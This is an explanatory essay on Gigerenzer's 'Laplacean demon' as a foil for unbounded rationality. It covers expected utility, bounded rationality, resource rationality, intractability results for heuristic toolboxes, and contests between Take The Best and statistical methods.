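# The Laplacean demon: Gigerenzer's foil of unbounded rationality

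## What is the Laplacean demon, and which theories does it stand for?

The Laplacean demon is an imagined reasoner with no limits on its time, knowledge or computing power. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues use it to represent theories in psychology, economics and the study of animal behaviour that treat minds as if they had no such limits. They call the outlook behind these theories unbounded rationality. They argue instead that people and animals mostly decide by simple rules, and decide well when the rules suit the surroundings. The dispute is about both how people reach decisions and whether those decisions should be judged by the standard of an ideal reasoner.

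### Laplace's intelligence and the history of the label

In 1814 the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it, and was vast enough to analyse these data. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Philosophers usually discuss this being in arguments about determinism. Klein, in *Be Careful What You Wish for*, gives the standard version, in which anyone with complete knowledge of the universe at one moment could in principle predict its state at any other.

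Gigerenzer takes from Laplace the contrast between a mind that sees everything and human beings, who have to act on uncertain knowledge. He has little interest in Laplace's determinism. In *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, the opening chapter of the 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, Gigerenzer and Todd trace the contrast to John Locke, who in 1690 set an omniscient God against humans living in the "twilight of probability". They read Laplace as keeping Locke's contrast but making it secular.

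The label is older than that chapter. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complained that many models of inference treat the mind as a "Laplacean Demon", and credited the philosopher William Wimsatt, who had written on the subject in 1976. Gigerenzer (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, applied the phrase to most theories of inductive inference. The 1999 chapter refers instead to "demons" and "Laplace's superintelligence", and Gigerenzer and Todd explain that they mean "demon" in the Greek sense of a divine being, with nothing evil about it. According to the National Humanities Center's page *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings*, Wimsatt's 2007 book contrasts Laplace's demon with a backwoods mechanic who repairs machines with whatever is at hand, and holds that evolution works like the mechanic. In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, Wimsatt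 objects to "in principle" idealizations of human aims and methods as both false and unsuited to limited beings.

The theories that the demon represents have changed a little over the years. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Goldstein used it chiefly to represent statistical methods, above all multiple regression, which predicts a quantity by weighting several pieces of information and adding them up. Their demon finds all the relevant information, computes the weights and combines everything. By 1999 the leading examples were the maximization of expected utility and Bayesian models, in which a reasoner revises probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. No machine can list everything that might follow from a marriage, but an argument based on that impossibility doesn't apply to regression, which any laptop can run on a table of data.

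### Four visions of rationality

Gigerenzer and Todd sort theories of rationality into two kinds of demon and two kinds of bounded reasoner.

Theories of unbounded rationality take little or no account of limits on time, knowledge and computation. The best-known is the maximization of expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. In this theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

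In models of optimization under constraints, a reasoner stops searching for information when the drawbacks of searching further outweigh the benefits. Gigerenzer and Todd still class these models as demons, because working out the value of further search can take more knowledge and computation than unbounded rationality does. They acknowledge that many researchers, perhaps most, use "bounded rationality" to mean optimization under constraints. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, disliked that usage so much that he once told them, half joking and half angry, that he had thought of suing.

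For Simon, an American social scientist, bounded rationality is good reasoning by minds with limited resources, in environments whose structure matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes his 1955 aim of replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, in the environments where they live. He later compared rational behaviour to the work of a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the computing capacity of the actor.

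His favourite illustration of the mental blade was chess, where a best move always exists but nobody can calculate it in reasonable time. For the environmental blade, he imagined animals that need only food. If food lies in randomly scattered heaps, an animal can find it by running around at random and doesn't need to learn. Learning and memory become useful when food is hidden in patches that certain signs reveal. To explain why the first animal can manage without them, an observer has to study its environment as well as its mind.

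Satisficing, Simon's best-known proposal, means taking the first option that meets a preset level of acceptability. It suits choices where options appear one at a time and the chooser knows little about later ones. Gigerenzer and Todd borrow an example from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighting commanders. A commander thinks of one course of action, imagines carrying it out, and acts on it if the result looks good enough. Otherwise, the commander considers another.

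But setting the level of acceptability can itself take a lot of thought, so Gigerenzer and Todd see the purest form of bounded rationality in the fast-and-frugal heuristic, an explicit rule for searching, stopping and deciding that uses little information and computation. Their chapter opens with an example from a San Diego hospital, where doctors measured as many as 19 cues (pieces of information that help to predict something unknown) when a heart-attack patient arrived. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues built a decision tree that asks at most three yes-or-no questions. If systolic blood pressure is below 91, the patient is at high risk. Otherwise the doctor looks at age, and a patient under 62.5 is at low risk. For anyone older, the presence or absence of sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, determines the risk level. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics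 that make us smart*, add that such trees are easy to use but may take heavy computation to construct. Other heuristics avoid that computation, among them Take The Best, which chooses between two options on the first cue that tells them apart.

Satisficing and fast-and-frugal heuristics overlap because some satisficing rules, but not all, need little information and computation. These simpler rules rely on the structure of the environment to make up for what they leave out. Gigerenzer and Todd call the fit between a decision strategy and the structure of its environment "ecological rationality", and the mind's collection of heuristics the "adaptive toolbox".

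This scheme has no separate branch for the famous research of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who catalogued systematic errors in human judgment from the 1970s on. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that the two psychologists kept the demon's standard and merely reported that people fall short of it, even though their research seems opposed to belief in a demon. Gigerenzer argued in 1997 that the errors also have little to do with Simon. In the best-known demonstration, participants read a sketch of Linda, a former student activist, and most judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That breaks a law of probability, because two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. But a person can apply this law without a calculator, a search or any knowledge of Linda, whereas Simon studied problems too hard to solve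 exactly.

### Darwin's question

Gigerenzer and Todd illustrate the visions of rationality with a note Charles Darwin wrote on a scrap of paper at 29, a couple of years after the voyage of the *Beagle*. Under the heading "This is the Question", he drew up two columns in pencil, one for marrying and one for not marrying. The first listed children, a constant companion ("better than a dog anyhow") and someone to look after the house, but also a terrible loss of time to visiting relatives. In the second he put freedom to travel, clever conversation at clubs and more money for books, but also nobody to care for him in old age. Beneath the first column he wrote "Marry – Marry – Marry Q. E. D." He married Emma Wedgwood the following year.

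Suppose that Darwin had maximized expected utility. He would first have listed every possible consequence of marrying, well beyond the few on his page. To each he would have attached a probability and a value, then multiplied each pair and added up the products:

V(marry) = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the consequences, the p's are their probabilities and the u's are their values to Darwin. In an invented example, marriage brings companionship with a probability of 0.8 and a value of 50, children with 0.9 and 30, and lost time with 0.95 and −40. The products are 40, 27 and −38, so marriage scores 29. Single life brings freedom with a probability of 0.9 and a value of 30, and a lonely old age with 0.7 and −40. The products are 27 and −28, for a score of −1, so Darwin marries.

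The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to obtain. Gigerenzer and Todd point out that Darwin might have needed years of research to get reliable figures, time he could have spent on barnacles or on the *Origin of Species*. The textbook theory is in one respect even more demanding than their example. It defines expected utility over consequences of which exactly one will occur, whereas Darwin's entries can all come true together. Unless their values simply add, he would have to evaluate every combination of entries, and ten yes-or-no entries yield 1,024 combinations for each option.

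A fast-and-frugal Darwin would use a single reason to decide whether to marry. Just before the "Q. E. D." he pictures a solitary life in a "smoky dirty London house" and contrasts it with a wife on a sofa, a good fire and books. Gigerenzer and Todd suggest that companionship alone may have decided the question. They explain that deciding this way might be sensible, because to combine his reasons Darwin would have needed to state how many conversations with clever friends equal one child. If reasons can't be compared like this, a person may have to rely on one good reason.

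Darwin never recorded how he made up his mind, so this is weak evidence about him, and Gigerenzer and Todd offer it only as a thought experiment. Darwin filled two columns with reasons and then weighed the loss of his freedom on the back of the sheet, which someone who stops at the first decisive reason would not usually do. Allen, whose commentary *The evolution of rational demons* (2000) appeared alongside the précis, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people may do well to consider all their reasons when a mistake would be serious, and that perhaps it was no accident that Darwin tried to.

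### Is the target fairly drawn?

The image of the Laplacean demon fits an expected-utility maximizer's computing power and knowledge of the possibilities, but only loosely fits its knowledge of what will happen. Laplace's intelligence knows which future will come, while the maximizer knows only how probable each future is. Gigerenzer and Todd grant this difference and say that lack of certainty is the only human limit that theories of unbounded rationality include. The maximizer still has a full list of options and consequences, a probability and a value for every consequence, and unlimited computing power. Most formal models also assume what philosophers call logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already accepts.

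A more serious complaint is that nobody has to do the calculations. In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, preferences come first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms (they are complete and consistently ordered, for instance), then numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The numbers describe the pattern of choices, not what went on in the chooser's head. On this reading, the theory doesn't require Darwin's years of research. Simon knew this well and thought the theory's flaw was that it left out the process.

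The economist Milton Friedman gave a general defence of this omission in 1953. He argued that people need only behave *as if* they maximized expected utility, and that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Gigerenzer and Todd's first answer was that unbounded rationality does not describe how people think, and they told the story of a philosopher agonizing over a job offer. When a colleague advised him to maximize his expected utility, as he was always writing about doing, he replied, "Come on, this is serious." Their answer does not refute Friedman's argument, because he never said that people do the calculation.

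Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, gives a better answer to Milton Friedman's as-if defence by applying the test Friedman himself proposed, which is how well a theory predicts. Gigerenzer cites a 2014 review in which the economist Daniel Friedman and three colleagues examined some fifty years of evidence on utility functions. They rated the functions' power to predict new data, as opposed to fitting data already in hand, as "poor-to-nonexistent", and found no convincing cases where they predicted better than naïve alternatives. Gigerenzer also cites the Federal Reserve's failure to foresee the 2008 crisis, but this is much weaker evidence, since a macroeconomic forecast can go wrong for many reasons unrelated to utility.

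Others defend the demon as an ideal. Allen argued that simple rules are safe in a passive environment but risky among rivals. An opponent who knows that someone judges the size of cities by whether they have a university can pick pairs of cities for which the rule fails. Training in logic and probability would then be worth the effort. Todd and Gigerenzer replied that simple rules for detecting cheats can also protect people in social exchange, and that strict logic can make a person predictable and therefore easy to exploit. Neither side established how often each danger arises.

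The founders of expected utility theory claimed less for it than many of their successors did. Leonard Savage, who set out the axioms of the subjective version in 1954, held that it sets a standard only in "small worlds", where the agent knows every possible future state of the world and every consequence of each action. He wrote that it would be "ridiculous" to apply it where unforeseen events can happen, or to intractable problems, which no known method can solve practically as they grow larger. By that rule the theory never applied to Darwin's question, and on this point Savage and Gigerenzer agree. Gigerenzer adds in a 2024 essay that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not present the theory as a norm in any of the three editions of their book. He blames Milton Friedman and other social scientists for promoting it to a universal theory of rational choice, and says that the psychologists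 of the 1970s then took it more seriously as a norm than many economists did.

Gigerenzer acknowledges taking a side in this debate, and his history depends on whom one counts as the theory's founders. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the claim that rational agents *ought* to maximize expected utility to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Still, if Gigerenzer's account of Savage is right, the demon fairly represents how later theorists used the theory, but not how Savage framed it.

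Savage also saw that the theory can require wasteful computation, even when there are no unforeseen events. To comply fully with the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π has to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In 1967 he asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

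## Does counting the cost of thinking remove the demon?

Savage's bettor would do better to guess the remote digit of π than to compute it, and a theory that includes the cost of thinking should imply this. Economists had begun to count a related cost a few years earlier, when George Stigler pointed out in 1961 that buyers have to spend time and money searching for information. Models of optimization under constraints built on his idea. Gigerenzer and Todd think these models make the demon stronger, even though they seem to allow for human limits.

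### The regress

Suppose Darwin, deciding whether to marry, has written down two consequences of marriage, companionship and children, with a probability and a value for each. To decide whether looking for a third is worthwhile, he considers everything it might be, estimates a probability and a value for each candidate, works out how far each would shift his decision, and averages the results. Estimating the benefit of further search this way takes the same kind of knowledge as maximizing expected utility. He also has to estimate what he would give up by searching, including whatever else he could do with the time, such as dissecting barnacles. He then repeats all this before looking for each further consequence.

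This estimating also takes time, so a consistent optimizer must ask whether it is worth the time, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Gigerenzer and Todd remark that even a Darwin with unbounded rationality could decide faster than such an optimizer.

The argument makes two objections, one about knowledge and one about the regress, and the one about knowledge is easier to answer. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, write that calculating the best stopping point requires "new kinds of omniscience", because the reasoner must foresee what further search would bring, what it would cost and what opportunities it would use up. But an optimizer needs only the probabilities of these things. Take their example of shopping for a used car, with invented numbers. Prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between £4,000 and £6,000, and each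 visit to a seller costs £40 in time and fares. If the best offer so far is £4,400, the next car has a one-in-five chance of being cheaper, with an average saving of £200 if it is. The expected saving is therefore £40, exactly the cost of the visit. The best policy is to keep looking until a car costs £4,400 or less, and then buy it. This policy requires no foresight and looks just like satisficing.

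The buyer does have to know the spread of prices, whereas Darwin has no comparable knowledge about the consequences of marriage he hasn't thought of. So the complaint about knowledge applies outside Savage's small worlds, but much less inside them. The regress is also a problem for the car buyer, because the £40 leaves out the cost of working out the rule.

Simon objected to this reading of his term in print in 1991: "bounded rationality is not the study of optimization in relation to task environments". The economist Thomas Sargent, who read the term as constrained optimization, observed that models of bounded agents have more parameters and harder mathematics than models of unbounded agents, and thought this was why economists kept using the unbounded models. Gigerenzer and Todd reply that his observation applies only to constrained optimization, since "rationality need not be optimization,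 and bounds need not be constraints".

Gigerenzer and Todd make a partial exception for the psychologist John Anderson, although they also cite his work as an example of constrained optimization. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) describe his method, rational analysis, in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. A researcher specifies the goals of a mental system, models the environment to which it is adapted, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, derives the best behaviour, compares that with the evidence, and then refines the theory and starts again. Gigerenzer and Todd like the attention to the environment. They say the method doesn't reveal which mental mechanism produces the behaviour, but gives a more realistic standard for assessing proposed mechanisms. According to Rich and colleagues, Anderson's successors often skipped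 the step about computational limits, and some took "minimal assumptions" to mean none.

### Resource rationality

In rational analysis the researcher does the optimizing, and the person under study need not do any. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths keep this division of labour in their theory of resource rationality, but put the cost of computing into the problem from the start. In its simplest form, their proposal is to pick, from the set H of heuristics that a mind could run, the one with the best balance of results and costs:

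h* = arg max [ E(utility of the result of h) − E(cost of computing h) ], for h in H

E stands for an expected value, and "arg max" means the h that makes the expression in brackets largest. Suppose a quick rule earns 80 points on average, minus 5 for the computation it uses, while a careful method earns 85, minus 15. The quick rule nets 75 and the careful method 70, so the quick rule is resource-rational even though it gives worse answers. Savage's bettor is also better off guessing if the prize is £10 and computing the digit costs £20, because a guess is worth £1 on average and the computation loses £10.

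A psychologist can take the time to do this calculation on a computer, while the person making the decision only uses the winning heuristic and never compares it with others. Rich and colleagues quote Lieder and Griffiths as saying that people never have to solve the constrained problem directly, because evolution has already found a good mechanism for most decisions. Where several heuristics are available, Lieder and Griffiths suppose that another heuristic chooses among them.

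This stops the regress for the person, who no longer has to justify each piece of thinking before doing it, because the psychologist's calculations don't use up the person's time. Resource rationality therefore avoids the argument that Gigerenzer and Todd made against Darwin the optimizer when it is used as a standard for judging decisions. Someone can call a strategy wasteful without expecting its user to have calculated the waste. But resource rationality is incomplete as an explanation of how people decide, because it still has to account for how they came to have the right heuristics.

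Saying that people merely behave *as if* they had solved an intractable problem would not help. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2018) examines the five most sensible readings of that phrase and concludes that none avoids the difficulty. If people's behaviour matched the solution in every case, some process in them would have to produce it, and no practical process can do that for an intractable problem. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) likewise rejects the claim that the mind solves such problems with heuristics, and argues that psychologists should instead revise their account of which problem the mind is solving. Lieder and Griffiths can accept this, since they credit people with strategies that need little computation, not with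 perfect answers. But they, like Gigerenzer and Todd, still have to explain where the strategies come from.

### Which heuristic, and when?

In a commentary printed with Todd and Gigerenzer's précis, the psychologist Richard Cooper agreed that real agents can't be demons and that simple rules can produce good decisions. But he asked which rule people use on which occasion. Without an answer, he argued, a defender of the theory can attribute any awkward experimental result to some heuristic that nobody has identified yet, which makes the theory impossible to refute. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had made much the same complaint about Tversky and Kahneman.

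Aidan Feeney, another commentator, argued that the regress was also a problem for those who had raised it. A bird feeding its young may have a single inherited rule, and so no choice to make. But an investor who could use either a quick rule or a slower weighing of the evidence has to decide which to use, then how to make that decision, and so on. Contributors to the 1999 book had suggested that past experience prompts the choice of strategy. Feeney objected that people also cope with problems for which experience hasn't prepared them.

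Todd and Gigerenzer answered that people usually have few heuristics to choose from. A heuristic for estimating a quantity can't be used to sort things into categories, and a person with no idea which cue is the most reliable can't use Take The Best. For the remaining cases they adopted a suggestion from the philosopher Adam Morton, who argued in *Heuristics all the way up?* (2001) that people can use similar heuristics to choose among heuristics. A person might use simple learning from rewards to rank strategies by past success, then try them in that order. This doesn't start a regress, because the person isn't looking for the best strategy. Several strategies often do about equally well, so a poor choice does little harm.

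That is a good answer to Feeney, but Lieder and Griffiths can give it too. The regress comes from requiring every stage of thinking to be optimal, including the thinking about thinking. A reasoner who drops that requirement at some stage can stop there, whether or not anyone has counted the time and effort that thinking takes. The regress argument therefore rules out a Darwin who must optimize his own optimizing, but not a theory in which psychologists do the optimizing for him.

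Todd and Gigerenzer answered Cooper's question less fully. They could state the exact conditions under which one heuristic, which favours a recognized option over an unrecognized one, is useful, but they conceded that most such conditions were still to be discovered. A later experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006), cited in Sweers's *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (2015), suggested that people learn from rewards which strategy to apply.

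### The cost of stocking the toolbox

This theory relies heavily on learning and evolution, and a group of researchers around Iris van Rooij asked whether these processes could do what it requires. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) accept that each heuristic is easy to run, but argue that the demon is now hidden in the assumption that evolution, development or learning fits the heuristics to their environments.

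To test that assumption they needed an exact problem. In the version that Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) give in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, an environment is a list of situations. In each situation certain events are present or absent, and certain actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is an ordered list of cues with an action attached to each. The first cue that holds triggers its action, and a default action covers the case where none holds. A toolbox contains a set of these heuristics and a selector, built in the same way, which picks one of them. Its ecological rationality is a simple fraction:

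er = number of situations in which the toolbox picks a satisfactory action ÷ number of situations

The problem is to find, for a given environment, a toolbox of limited size that reaches some minimum score.

With ten actions and ten events there are about 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ toolboxes to search, and with forty events about 6 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Size by itself doesn't make a problem intractable, because some enormous spaces can be searched quickly. Computer scientists show that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. In their 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues imagine a parent who discovers an easy way to turn any scheduling problem into a map for a child to colour, so that a correct colouring gives a workable schedule. If colouring were always easy, scheduling would be too. But scheduling is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as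 every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so colouring must be NP-hard as well. Otworowska and colleagues translated a known NP-hard problem about networks into the problem of finding a toolbox.

Rich and colleagues then tried to make the toolbox problem easier and mostly failed. It stays NP-hard even when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist, and even when the old toolbox was good and the environment has changed by only one event, situation or action. A small change in the environment can require rearranging the whole toolbox, so gradual improvement may get stuck far from any good solution.

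They also prove hardness for every minimum score above zero, but this is a weaker objection to the theory than it sounds. If every situation has at least one satisfactory action and there are only two actions, a toolbox that always takes the action that is satisfactory more often scores at least one half. Counting is enough to find that action. With ten actions, the same method guarantees at least a tenth. Low scores can therefore be hard to reach only where there are very many actions, or where in some situations no action is satisfactory.

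In 2020 Rich and colleagues extended the proof to resource-rational minds and to minds made up of many specialized modules. Adapting either is NP-hard. A maximizer of expected utility is easy to evolve, because it needs only a short fixed program that tries every option and takes the best, but running that program is hard. Theories that make decisions easy to compute have the opposite problem, because the adaptation they depend on is hard. Rich and colleagues don't infer that the toolbox is a fiction. They think it likely that evolution did only part of the adapting and left people able to configure their own strategies, in a world that happens to present solvable tasks.

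Toolbox theorists can reply that our ancestors had to adapt to one world, not to every possible one. This is a strong defence, because NP-hardness describes a whole family of problems as they grow and implies nothing about any single member. Rich and colleagues agree that the hard cases may never come up in nature, but they want toolbox theorists to explain what rules them out, and they don't accept luck as the answer. A fair coin can land tails a hundred times in a row, but anyone who saw it happen would look for another explanation, and in a changing environment the luck would have to hold repeatedly.

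Some of what they ask for already exists. Sweers proved that adaptation becomes efficient under certain restrictions on the environment, though nobody has shown that natural environments meet those restrictions. There is also a little evidence from simulation. In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues (2015) evolved toolboxes on a computer, and some were good enough to survive but not ecologically rational. They called these results preliminary.

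### Putting cues in order

The same difficulty appears inside a single heuristic. Take The Best checks cues one at a time, so its accuracy depends on their order. Ten cues have 3,628,800 possible orders. The 19 cues that doctors measured in San Diego have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, and checking a million orders a second would take nearly 3,900 years. In *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved that finding the best order is NP-hard and that, on the usual assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee an order within a fixed factor of the best. Laura Martignon had contributed to the 1999 book, so the result came partly from inside the research program.

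But Take The Best orders cues by validity, which is how often a cue picks the right option when it distinguishes between the two. Anyone with a set of examples can calculate this for each cue separately and sort the cues. The resulting order may not be the best possible, but Todd and Gigerenzer ask only that it be good enough.

The best order can be found when there are only a few cues. The number of comparisons a cue settles depends on which cues came before it, not on their order. A computer can therefore store the best score for each subset of cues and build up from there, which takes about five million steps for 19 cues. The work slightly more than doubles with each extra cue, so this method would be impractical for a hundred cues. NP-hardness concerns that kind of growth, which may never matter for a heuristic that uses only a handful of cues.

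Models of learning also make it easier to believe that ordinary cases are milder than the worst ones. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019), a random search over cue orders settled quickly on good ones. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) describes a program that learns Take The Best from separate building blocks, such as rules for stopping a search. Both papers concern only this one heuristic, and neither refutes the proofs about whole toolboxes.

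### What the proofs assume

All these hardness results rest on the conjecture that P differs from NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those whose "yes" answers it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. However, Quanta Magazine still listed the question as open in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (December 2026). To apply the results to evolution, which works partly by chance, Rich and colleagues also assume that random choices don't make hard problems easy.

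The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The theorems about toolboxes and cue orders still hold, because none of them depended on the hypothesis. But people often explain "NP-hard" by pointing to exponential growth, which P ≠ NP alone never implied and the refuted hypothesis no longer supports. A method might need 2 to the power √n steps for a problem of size n. When n is 60, that is only about 200 steps, against a billion billion for 2 to the power n. When n is 10,000, it is still about 10³⁰. Such growth is slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial, so the problem remains intractable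 in the technical sense, though cases of moderate size may be manageable.

A proof that P equals NP would weaken both sides' arguments far more. The theorems would no longer show that adapting a toolbox is intractable. Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who reject some Bayesian models of the mind because the computations are NP-hard, would lose one of their arguments against the demon.

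## Can a simple rule match a reasoner that uses all the information?

Gigerenzer and his colleagues have another argument against the demon that doesn't depend on how hard anything is to compute. They claim that someone who ignores most of the available information can judge as accurately as someone who uses all of it, and sometimes more accurately. Many psychologists had thought that people who use rules of thumb accept more mistakes to save time and effort. The evidence against that view comes mainly from computer contests between Take The Best and statistical methods.

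### How Take The Best works

Take The Best answers questions with two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Its cues are yes-or-no facts about the cities, and a "yes" suggests a larger population. In the version that Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested, it has four steps:

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, look up the most valid cue for each city.
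3. If one city has a "yes" and the other has a "no" or a blank, stop searching. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue.
4. Choose the city with the "yes". If you run out of cues, guess.

Suppose someone in the 1990s has heard of both Hamburg and Heidelberg. Neither is the national capital, so the most valid cue doesn't help. The second cue is whether a city has been an exposition site, which she doesn't know for either. The third is whether it has a football team in the top division. Hamburg has one and Heidelberg doesn't, so she answers Hamburg, whatever she knows about their universities or railway lines.

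The football cue is right in 87% of the pairs it distinguishes. The capital cue is never wrong, but it distinguishes only the 2% of pairs that include Berlin.

### The two contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the first contest in 1996, using nine cues and all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognized none, some or all of the cities, and who knew none, some or all of the facts about the cities they recognized. In a survey of 26 Chicago students, the cities they recognized were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave the simulated people the same advantage.

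Colleagues in statistics and economics suggested methods they expected to beat Take The Best, and five of these were tested against it. Tallying counts the "yes" answers for each city, and weighted tallying weights each "yes" by the validity of its cue. Two linear models also subtract points for each "no". One weights all cues equally, and the other weights them by validity. Multiple regression computes the weights that best fit the actual populations, allowing for overlap between the cues.

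Across all states of knowledge, Take The Best and weighted tallying both averaged 65.8% correct answers, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. The two linear models averaged about 62%. Take The Best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while the other methods always used all 20.

The linear models did worse because most German cities lack most of the features on the list, so a familiar city could lose enough points to rank below an unfamiliar one. The gap closed when Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave these models the recognition step too. The close result among the other methods is more interesting, but regression was tested on the same 83 cities whose populations it had used to compute its weights.

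For the 1999 book, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein held a larger contest with 20 sets of data. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which of two professors earned more and which of two mammals slept longer. This time the researchers also tested prediction, by fitting each method to half of the cases and then testing it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

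| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Dawes's Rule (cues for minus cues against) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (Take The Best with cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression came first on the known data but third on the new cases. It lost nine points between the two tests, while each of the simple rules lost four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that they asked experienced decision theorists to predict this result during talks. The theorists consistently predicted that Take The Best would score five to ten points below regression, and none predicted that it would score higher.

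Regression might have done better with fewer cues. In their commentary *On the descriptive validity and prescriptive utility of fast and frugal models* (2000), Harries and Dhami pointed out that researchers normally drop cues whose apparent influence could be due to chance. The regressions in the contests kept these cues, and dropping them would have made the comparison fairer.

### Why ignoring information can help

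Regression's fall is mainly due to overfitting, which means matching the accidents of past data so closely that predictions of new cases get worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted increasingly flexible curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but predictions for other days improved only up to a polynomial of degree 4. Beyond that, predictions got worse because the curves followed chance warm and cold spells as well as the seasons.

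Statisticians divide the error of such predictions into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same kind of curve to many samples, bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of the curves. Variance is how much the curves differ from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A flexible method has little bias but can have high variance. In an invented example where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, Gigerenzer and Brighton found that curves of degree 2 predicted better than curves of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curves could match the pattern exactly.

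Regression has to estimate a weight for each cue while allowing for all the others, and these estimates vary a lot in small samples. Take The Best only has to order the cues, and it ignores the connections between them. A more thorough version re-estimates each cue's validity for the cases that earlier cues have left undecided. It fits known data better, but it predicted new cases less well in the German cities data.

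The relative importance of the cues also matters. Suppose the best weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1. A city that wins on the first cue gets 4 points, and its rival can get at most 3 from the other two, so Take The Best, which stops at the first cue that distinguishes the cities, always makes the same choice as the weighted sum. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, a city that loses on the first cue can still win by 5 points to 4, so Take The Best will sometimes choose a different city from the weighted sum.

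Weights like 4, 2 and 1 explain how Take The Best can equal a weighted sum, but not how it can do better. They don't guarantee good predictions either, since people may have to learn the order of the cues from a few examples. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with weights of this kind, where Take The Best had no bias. It still predicted worse than the more thorough version because its variance was higher. In a second environment, its variance was lower and it predicted better.

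Take The Best also has trouble when one good feature tends to exclude another, as low prices and high quality do. Shanteau and Thomas simulated such choices in *Fast and frugal heuristics: What about unfriendly environments?* (2000). Choosing by the most important feature alone agreed with a full weighted sum 90% of the time when good features went together, but 76% of the time when they conflicted. Todd and Gigerenzer objected that no heuristic can beat a weighted sum if success is measured by agreement with that sum. Their objection is good for comparisons of city populations, which anyone can check, but weaker for shopping, where there is no independent right answer and the buyer may want to trade quality against price.

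### Stronger rivals

More flexible methods than regression might have beaten Take The Best. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared Take The Best with a neural network, two methods that compare each new case with stored ones, and a program that learns decision trees. They concluded that Take The Best performed well but not noticeably better than the others, and that its results gave no strong reason to prefer it as a model of the mind.

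According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Take The Best equalled or beat its rivals in Chater and colleagues' comparison when the methods trained on up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they trained on more. But Chater and colleagues tested each method on all the cities, including those it had trained on, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 and tested the methods only on new cities, Take The Best beat its rivals at every sample size. He found similar results on most of 20 data sets.

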